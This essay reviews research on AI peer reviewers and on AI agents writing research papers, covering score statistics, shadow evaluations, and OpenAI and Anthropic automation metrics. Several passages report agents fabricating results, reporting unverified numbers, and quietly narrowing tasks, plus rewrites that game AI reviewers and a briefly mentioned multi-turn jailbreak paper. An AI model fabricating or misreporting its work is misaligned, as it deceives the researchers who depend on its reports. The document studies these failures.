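Software could review far more papers than people can, and some reviewers already use it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which a detection program had labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. They argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, because these systems neither preserve the variety of human opinion nor resist manipulation.

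Baumann and colleagues measured how varied the reviews were by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. At ICLR, AI reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than other reviews (0.486 against 0.467, on a scale where identical reviews score 1). The difference was larger in a controlled test on 60 papers, where the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. The AI reviewers also reused questions that would suit almost any paper. One of them asked "how does the method handle" something in 21.7% of its reviews.

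Similar wording would matter less if the judgements were right. Human reviewers make different mistakes, though, and these partly cancel out, while AI reviewers with similar training may all make the same one. Suppose each review has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The average of n reviews then has an error variance of:

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

With four independent reviewers (r = 0), the variance falls to a quarter of σ². With r = 0.5, it falls only to 62.5% of σ², and extra reviews can't bring it below half of σ². Baumann and colleagues found that two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but the AI reviewers might also have agreed about real qualities that the humans overlooked.

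To test whether rewriting a paper could manipulate AI reviewers, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers along with its AI review and told it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites included no new experiments, but they raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of models and instructions. They added many hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and emphatic ones, such as "robust". The more substantial edits were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. Clearer writing can deserve a higher score, so some of the increase may be deserved. But even a small undeserved gain is a problem, because one rewrite cost about $0.25 and broke no conference rule.

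They also compared how well the two kinds of review predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one of each. The AUC, here the chance that a random accepted paper has a higher average score than a random rejected one, was 0.822 for human reviews and 0.710 for AI reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of more scores is less noisy. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked AI-generated, in which case their scores would predict decisions badly even if they were accurate.

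### The case for AI reviewers

The largest trial took place at AAAI, another major AI conference. Every paper in full review for its 2026 meeting received one clearly labelled AI review, and human reviewers still read every paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, including ones for correctness and significance, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft review.

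Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses and rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than human reviews and gave too much attention to minor issues. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

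Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the survey measures how useful the reviews seemed to those who answered. Biswas and colleagues also ran a more objective test, planting errors in published papers to make 783 altered versions. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a language model given a single instruction. The full system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything as an error would also score well.

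These results support using AI to find mistakes. They don't show that AI can decide which papers to accept, because the AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar pattern, in which AI reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

Other studies have tested AI as a judge. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagreed with each other less often than human committees do, but this may reflect the excessive similarity that Baumann and colleagues criticise. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues paired accepted and rejected ICLR papers at random, rewrote them as proposals, and asked models which paper in each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 61.1%.

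Claude's accuracy should be compared with that of a second human committee, which would also make mistakes. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, someone who used one committee's decisions to guess which of two papers the other had accepted, and tossed a coin when those decisions were the same, would have been right about two thirds of the time. Using average scores instead would raise this to about 78%, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Claude's 71.4% falls between these figures. However, Claude judged papers from a different conference, and many of them were already online, so its training data may have included some of the papers or their outcomes.

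An AI reviewer may therefore predict a committee's decision about as well as another committee would, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. It could help a conference sort submissions, but it would be much less suitable for training or testing an automated researcher, which would have a strong incentive to find what raises its score. More evidence on AI assistance should come from a randomised trial that NeurIPS is running in 2026. A person will still write each review, and area chairs will rate the reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had a language model's help.

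### One paper or several hundred

Acceptance is useful but limited evidence of a single paper's quality. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. A rejection predicts another rejection fairly well, but it doesn't show that the work is worthless. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

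Reviewers can judge an automated researcher more precisely than they can judge any one of its papers, because much of the luck in individual decisions averages out. Suppose the system submits 400 papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance. The standard error of its acceptance rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a system with a 15% rate. With four reviewers per paper, the 400 papers would need 1,600 reviews. A random sample of 50 papers would need only 200, but the standard error would rise to 6.1 points.

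That calculation assumes the papers are independent, and an AI system's papers may not be. Si and colleagues had their agent generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 5% remained after they removed near-duplicates. If a system's 400 papers were variations on 20 ideas, reviewers would learn little more from all 400 than from 20. A larger sample also can't correct mistakes that most reviewers share. If they tend to overrate ideas that sound new, or don't recognise borrowed ones, a large sample will give a precise estimate of an acceptance rate that is too high.

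A few acceptances mean much less if nobody knows how many papers the system submitted. If it submits 200 weak papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, about ten will be accepted, and the chance of at least one acceptance is over 99.99%. A developer who announced only the successes could make the system look like a capable researcher. This is another case of the winner's curse, and the remedy is again to retest the winners, here by having a second committee review the accepted papers. If all 200 papers are equally weak, that committee will probably accept at most one of the ten.

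Retesting papers takes another group of experts and several more weeks. AI reviewers would make retesting affordable, but they would also let a developer rewrite every paper until its score rose, at about 25 cents per attempt.

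## AI-written research judged by human experts

People have reviewed only a few papers that AI systems wrote largely on their own. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) say the first to pass peer review came from The AI Scientist-v2, which they built at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several academic institutions. They submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

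### Three papers at a workshop

The system needs only a broad theme to start. A language model proposes ideas, searches a database of papers and discards any idea that is too close to earlier work. The system runs experiments in four stages: a basic working version, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. At each stage it tries many versions of the code in parallel, repairing some that crash and refining some that run. A language model then picks the best version to start the next stage. Finally, the system writes the paper. Scientific American notes that the system relies on existing models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the new part is the software that coordinates them.

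People chose which papers to submit. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that they kept the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right, but they did not change the work itself. They argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. This is a fair defence of the papers, but one success in three is not the system's success rate, because the three exclude the outputs people discarded.

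The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones. They gave the successful paper scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled how to disclose and evaluate such papers.

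The paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who can work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 can also work out (3 + 4) × 2 without having seen it before. The system tried to encourage this ability in a neural network by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × change in the network's internal representation between steps

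The network reads an expression one step at a time, and λ sets the strength of a training penalty on abrupt changes from one step to the next. In tests on artificial arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The reviewers liked the clear report of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have helped. The team also found that the paper did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, that some figure captions were inaccurate, and that the training and test data may have overlapped.

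A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a narrower theme and a lower standard for acceptance. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for papers on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. One acceptance out of three is below the workshop's average, but luck could explain the difference. If three submissions each had a 70% chance, the workshop would accept at most one of them about 22% of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3²). The team's researchers judged that one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

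Yamada and colleagues expect later versions to do better, because the system's papers have improved with each generation of language models. The evidence for this trend comes from an AI reviewer they built. When they tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, it accepted about 52% of the papers the conference had rejected. That is roughly three times the rate for a second human committee at NeurIPS. A lenient reviewer can still detect a trend, but its approval is weak evidence that a paper is publishable.

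### A main-conference acceptance

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists one AI-written paper that reached the main programme of a major conference. In 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading natural language processing conference, had accepted *Tempest*, a paper by its system Zochi. *Tempest* presents an automatic way to jailbreak a language model, or get it to break its safety rules, over several turns of conversation.

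The human contribution is not entirely clear. Kirgis and colleagues write in one place that people only helped prepare the manuscript, and in another that people also helped with internal review and the rebuttal. The difference matters because a good rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind. The accepted paper lists Andy Zhou and Ron Arel as its authors. The topic may also have suited an AI system, since a jailbreak either gets the forbidden answer or doesn't, which makes success fairly easy to measure. The acceptance shows that a system with some human help can produce a publishable paper, but not how often it does so.

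### Results from experiments that failed

A paper can read well even if its experiments never worked. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 201 tasks based on workshop topics from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. An agent thinks of an idea, writes a proposal, runs experiments and writes the paper. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score its work.

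The early stages went well, with the six models that proposed ideas averaging between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10 overall. For the experiments, Chen, Xiong and colleagues gave ten of the tasks to Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In about 80% of cases, the agent produced invalid or fabricated results. Typically its code failed and, instead of reporting the failure, it made up results or reported results it had not verified. If the 80% means eight tasks out of ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%, so the exact rate is uncertain but the problem was clearly common.

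The language models used as judges rated the finished papers about two points higher for clarity than for soundness, whichever of three models wrote them. Claude also scored Claude Code's experiments higher than Gemini did, either because it favoured work produced by Claude or because it gave higher scores in general. To check the judges, ten experts who had reviewed for top conferences assessed the same work. A language model agreed with an expert about as closely as two experts agreed with each other, which is a modest standard because human reviewers often differ.

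*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes several other studies that found similar problems. In a 2025 study by Beel and colleagues, five of 12 experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. Luo and colleagues tested whether an audit could detect hidden flaws in the method. With only the manuscript, the audit was right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would score 50%. With the code and other working files, which conference reviewers rarely examine, its accuracy rose to 81.5%.

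### A question that experts had already studied

Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, designed a test with better-informed reviewers, called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent only the central question of a high-quality paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

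The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators, is about language models' personas, the stable patterns in how they behave. The research question is whether researchers can break a persona into traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The agent had to find a method, test whether the traits could vary independently, and show an effect on a behaviour it had not trained directly.

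The second paper, from the University of Toronto and collaborators, concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Given examples with known answers, it predicts the answers for new cases without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new data differ from the examples, as when a hospital starts treating different kinds of patients. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, such as from kilograms to pounds. The alarm also had to use a distinctive feature of this type of model.

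The agent for both questions was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, software that gives a model tools, instructions and a way to keep track of its work. Each run had a $3,000 budget for model use, separate credit for GPUs, a computer with full web access, and a 120-hour deadline. The agent could consult three outside AI reviewing tools and a second copy of the model that was given only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form.

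People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours when the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer would have rejected, and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of this helped the agents with the research itself.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In the personas run, the agent repeated a result on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The agents handled errors better than predicted. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

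### Why the authors rejected both papers

The graders used the NeurIPS scales.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agent in the TabPFN run tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. His experience suggested that the signals the agent tried are useless, so its experiments may have been right, but they did not show that untested signals would fail. The paper recommended a simpler alarm instead, based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen recognised it as essentially a method from earlier papers. The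 alarm also worked much better on artificial changes than on real ones (AUC of 0.76 against 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5).

In the personas run, the agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason for choosing them. Its main measure for each trait was the share of a model's words that appeared on a word list for that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that this measure might be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so a higher score doesn't show that anything deeper about its personality has changed. He also found the writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

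Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas. Africa was interested in one result about models that learn harmful behaviour in a narrow area and then misbehave more widely. When the agent trained models only on the style of such misbehaviour, it did not spread in the same way.

### Five failures in the logs

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why good starting ideas led to poor papers. They describe five failures, the first of which is poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped whatever failed, which risked losing good ideas along with bad ones. The agents started with the most ambitious idea, so this process left them with the least interesting one.

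The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. Over about fifteen rounds of review, the copy of the model acting as a reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. For example, it pointed out that failure with six statistics does not show that nothing could work. A researcher might have redesigned the experiment in response, but the agents usually narrowed the claim and added a caveat. The resulting papers were accurate about their limits but had little to report.

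The agents rarely started over. In the TabPFN run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had days left. It could have given the question to a new copy of itself with no record of the failed attempts, but it rarely used copies for this. The test may have contributed, since the agents had to write a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

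A fourth difficulty was the agents' use of time and money. The agent in the personas run planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the other agent spent about 40%, even though both could check their balance and were encouraged to use it all. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long a task should take, and that they do not account for their ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

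Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the runs went on. Each had a paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The collaborators disagree about why the agents lacked imagination. Some blame a shortage of creativity, while others think the agents could not reconsider their early conclusions. Restarting an agent with a clean memory might solve the second problem, but it won't help an agent that has no better ideas.

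### A second model and the scaffold

A commenter on the AI as Normal Technology essay about the study objects that the test measured the model and its scaffold together. Keeping a budget, remembering instructions and deciding when to start again all depend partly on the scaffold. Most of the collaborators had similar doubts beforehand. When asked whether a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure, three of the twelve said yes, eight maybe and one no.

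To test this, the team repeated the TabPFN run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. As before, the experiments were too small, the paper offered nothing new, and the AI reviewer rejected the drafts. The new agent did find and use a dataset with a real change in it, a clear improvement on the earlier reliance on artificial ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol managed its budget no better than the agents running on Opus. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It might have benefited from more money, which weakens the team's argument that more resources would not have changed the results. The team based that argument on the Opus agents, which left much of their budget unspent.

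The repeat makes it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the failures. The bug that interrupted the first runs is also an unlikely cause, because one run restarted 14 times and the other five, with no obvious difference in quality. But Codex received nearly the same instructions and less development work, so a scaffold built for long research projects might still do better. The team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup using logs from the pilot runs, but this helped little. Letting Opus reason for longer had helped more. The pilots ran without extended reasoning, and their papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the authors.

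### Graders who knew the author was an AI

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and co-wrote the study. Africa commented in his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. An outside reviewer wouldn't have had that complaint. The more specific objections are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from the experiments or whether a measure is circular.

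Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the questions they chose and the failures they noticed in the logs. They recruited collaborators with other views and asked twelve of them for predictions in advance. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, and individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The team released the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

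### Papers that AI reviewers accept

The shadow evaluations also give a small test of AI reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools available to the agents, recommended accepting early drafts of papers that experts later scored 1 and 2. The agents gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports. Their own AI reviewer was stricter, but its record is hard to interpret because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right both times.

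*ScientistTwo* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a research agent can write papers that meet the standard of top AI conferences. The Stanford tool accepted 72.1% of the agent's papers, and another AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, accepted 91.9%. Earlier agents did worse on the same tests, so the new one is probably better at something, but that could be either research or writing papers that AI reviewers accept. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

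*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but too weak for a main conference, and found little novelty in them. People reached a similar conclusion about The AI Scientist-v2, though nobody had calibrated these AI reviewers against human decisions.

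Some researchers who work with agents rate the results more highly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the agent drafts its authors checked were "not obviously worse than an average paper in the same fields". An average paper is a lower standard than a NeurIPS paper, so both views could be right. However, the authors' impression of drafts from their own runs is weaker evidence than a blind review.

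### One acceptance and two rejections

The 2026 shadow evaluations were a much harder test than the peer review that the AI Scientist-v2 passed in 2025, which helps explain why agents running on much newer models failed them. The AI Scientist-v2 could choose any question within the workshop's theme, and people could discard the projects that went badly. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to answer a particular question, and the graders received whatever they produced.

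The venues also treated failed ideas differently. The workshop had asked for negative results, and the paper it accepted reported that a method did not work. Both agents in the main shadow evaluations also got largely negative results, but their graders had asked for a working method. A careful report of an unsuccessful alarm might have suited the workshop, but only without the claim that no alarm could work.

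The reviewers' knowledge also mattered. Nguyen knew the earlier papers behind the TabPFN agent's alarm well enough to name them, while a workshop reviewer with a few hours might not have recognised them.

The two rejections alone can't show that agents do worse than a typical author. People wrote nearly all the submissions to ICLR's main conference in 2025, and 68% were rejected, so two picked at random would both have been rejected about 46% of the time (0.68²). Stronger evidence comes from the reviews, which describe basic errors of reasoning and design, and from similar failures with a second model. Even so, two questions are a small sample of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and to repeat shadow evaluations regularly.

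### Fifteen open problems

The closest thing to a larger follow-up comes from another team and mostly concerns the physical sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of American national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that would extend the scientists' own papers. One idea was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet, and the agents saw these in advance.

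Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, one on each idea. They had the original code and data and no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if its work was incomplete. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The logs showed that the agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom backtracked and reduced the scope of the task without saying so.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Many reported work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Only three agents produced papers that passed: GPT-6 Astra with 11, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the team found no misrepresented results in the final papers. Five subagents had invented or distorted results, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case.

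The grading was strict because a paper had to pass every item on its list. An agent that satisfied each of 30 items 98% of the time would pass all of them on only 55% of its papers (0.98³⁰). GPT-6 Astra applied the scientists' conditions to the papers, including its own, whereas in a shadow evaluation the scientists grade the papers themselves. GPT-6 Astra may have been lenient with itself, or it may have kept more honest records than the other agents, but it judged none of its own 15 papers to meet the scientists' standard.

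## What the labs' own records show

Agents have mostly done badly when experts judged them on whole papers. Inside the labs, researchers tend to give agents smaller jobs, such as watching a training run or repairing a script. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how often agents complete their tasks, whether they contribute ideas, and how fast each company's models improve. A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another, because an agent could complete every task in a project that improves no model, and a model could improve quickly just because its developers bought more chips.

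### How often agents complete their tasks

The most detailed figures on task success come from a report that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success varied widely with the kind of task. The table's figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's own summary.

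| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A researcher testing the curved learning-rate schedule could therefore rely on an agent much more to watch the runs than to start them. Agents may score well on monitoring partly because many runs go smoothly and the agent only has to leave them alone.

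A success rate near one half is useful only if someone can spot the failures cheaply. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. The researcher's expected time is:

expected time = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

At the March success rate, this comes to 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, a saving of 11 minutes. At the October rate, it is 2.12 hours, a saving of 53 minutes, so doubling the success rate increases the saving almost fivefold. But if checking took an hour and a half, the October total would be 3.12 hours, and the researcher would be faster working alone. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

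Leaving an agent to work unsupervised requires a success rate higher than 46%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

### What counts as a success

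According to its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent (an agentic classifier) to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out the uncertain cases can change the success rate substantially. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail, and the classifier labels the other 35 uncertain. The published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%, and it would be close to 46% only if the uncertain tasks succeeded about as often as the clear ones. Tasks with a pass/fail test probably make up more of the clear cases than open-ended analysis does, so the published rate may describe the work that is easier to verify.

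In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed autonomously, and Naam notes that OpenAI had also updated its method, so the two sets of results shouldn't be read as one trend. In both reports, success means that the agent did what the researcher asked, even if that was to run a pointless ablation.

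Another weakness is that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI itself warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers delegate 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks in March, the overall success rate is 36%. If they delegate 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks in October, it is 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either. Grouping tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because an easy three-hour task and a hard one fall into the same group.

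The success rate could also understate the improvement, because researchers give agents harder problems as they come to trust them. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. The company's research also changed during the same months. Documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%.

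OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by keeping a fixed set of old tasks and giving them to each new model. It could also calculate October's success rate for each kind of task, then average those rates, weighting each by that kind's share of March's tasks. Neither method would measure what agents can do on new kinds of work, but a rise in either figure would be much better evidence that the agents had improved.

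### Who had the ideas

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by Epoch AI's six phases of research work, which include "decide" for choices about priorities and "design" for research ideas. In January, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Token counts underweight planning, since a decision to scale up a recipe takes far less text than the code that carries it out.

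A more direct approach is to ask researchers where the ideas came from. For the November report, OpenAI asked about the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report. The answers for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, differed from those for post-training.

Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, and that the models only helped to implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

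Agents might contribute ideas to pretraining first because researchers can quickly test a suggestion on a small model, whereas people may need to judge whether a change has made an assistant more helpful. But a few recollections about two models can't establish this. The difference might also reflect which teams use Codex most, or how readily their members share credit.

These reports lag behind the agents' current abilities, since a model's core ideas usually date from well before its release. They also depend on memory and on what people consider a core idea. A researcher who has spent weeks talking to an agent may not remember which of them first suggested an idea, and may have personal reasons to favor one answer. A record of each suggestion and the experiment that followed would be more reliable.

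OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", poor work that people have to review closely before scaling it up. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The experiment tested one part of taste, choosing between existing ideas that a benchmark can score.

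### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when it reaches the automation level the company calls AL4, at which people still supervise the work. The index therefore doesn't measure unsupervised research. It also doesn't show who had the idea for the work.

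Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might have overstated how much of the work Claude led. Even occasional errors of this kind can distort a small share. If Claude led 10% of the work and the rater wrongly credited it with 18% of the rest, the index would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18, or about 26%. But the same error rate would have put the index at 18% or more in February, when it was under 1%, so a constant bias can't explain the rise. Rating errors could explain it only if the rater became more biased toward Claude or the work became harder to classify, which is possible now that people and agents share so many tasks. Asking people to rate a random sample from both months would test this.

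In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. That is compatible with an index of 26%. Suppose Claude took over 26% of the work so completely that it needed no human time, and the rest went on as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

A doubling would require a share of 50%. This calculation treats the index as a share of human working time and ignores any help Claude gives with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and faster researchers may have to wait for chips.

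### From more activity to more progress

Activity is the easiest thing for a lab to record. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. This measures effort rather than results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a problem. Fortune (2026) nonetheless described it as "more than three days of research output". By October, according to iXBT, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about two agents running around the clock.

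OpenAI's researchers clearly value this help. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. In a survey, 101 staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The survey's trades were hypothetical, though, and a tool can be valuable to its users without speeding up the whole company by the same amount.

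In a note from July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase in code might mean for a researcher's productivity. One version uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic model of how inputs combine into output:

productivity gain = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before using AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is √8, or 2.83. Other assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work give gains between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain is between 2.33 and 2.66. All of these estimates could be too low because they assume that AI helps only with code, or too high because agents may write more lines than a person would to do the same thing.

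Workers' own estimates tend to be much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. In an earlier experiment, METR (2026) found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

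### Faster progress and its causes

Models' scores are a better guide to progress than activity is. Both companies use versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. On OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

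The comparison gives at most a weak sign that progress has sped up. The two slopes come from different versions of the index, and their periods overlap, so any recent acceleration raises both. Even if the slopes were fully comparable, the extra 2.4 points a year could come from AI assistance, more computing power, better data or more staff. OpenAI notes that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but also that its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025.

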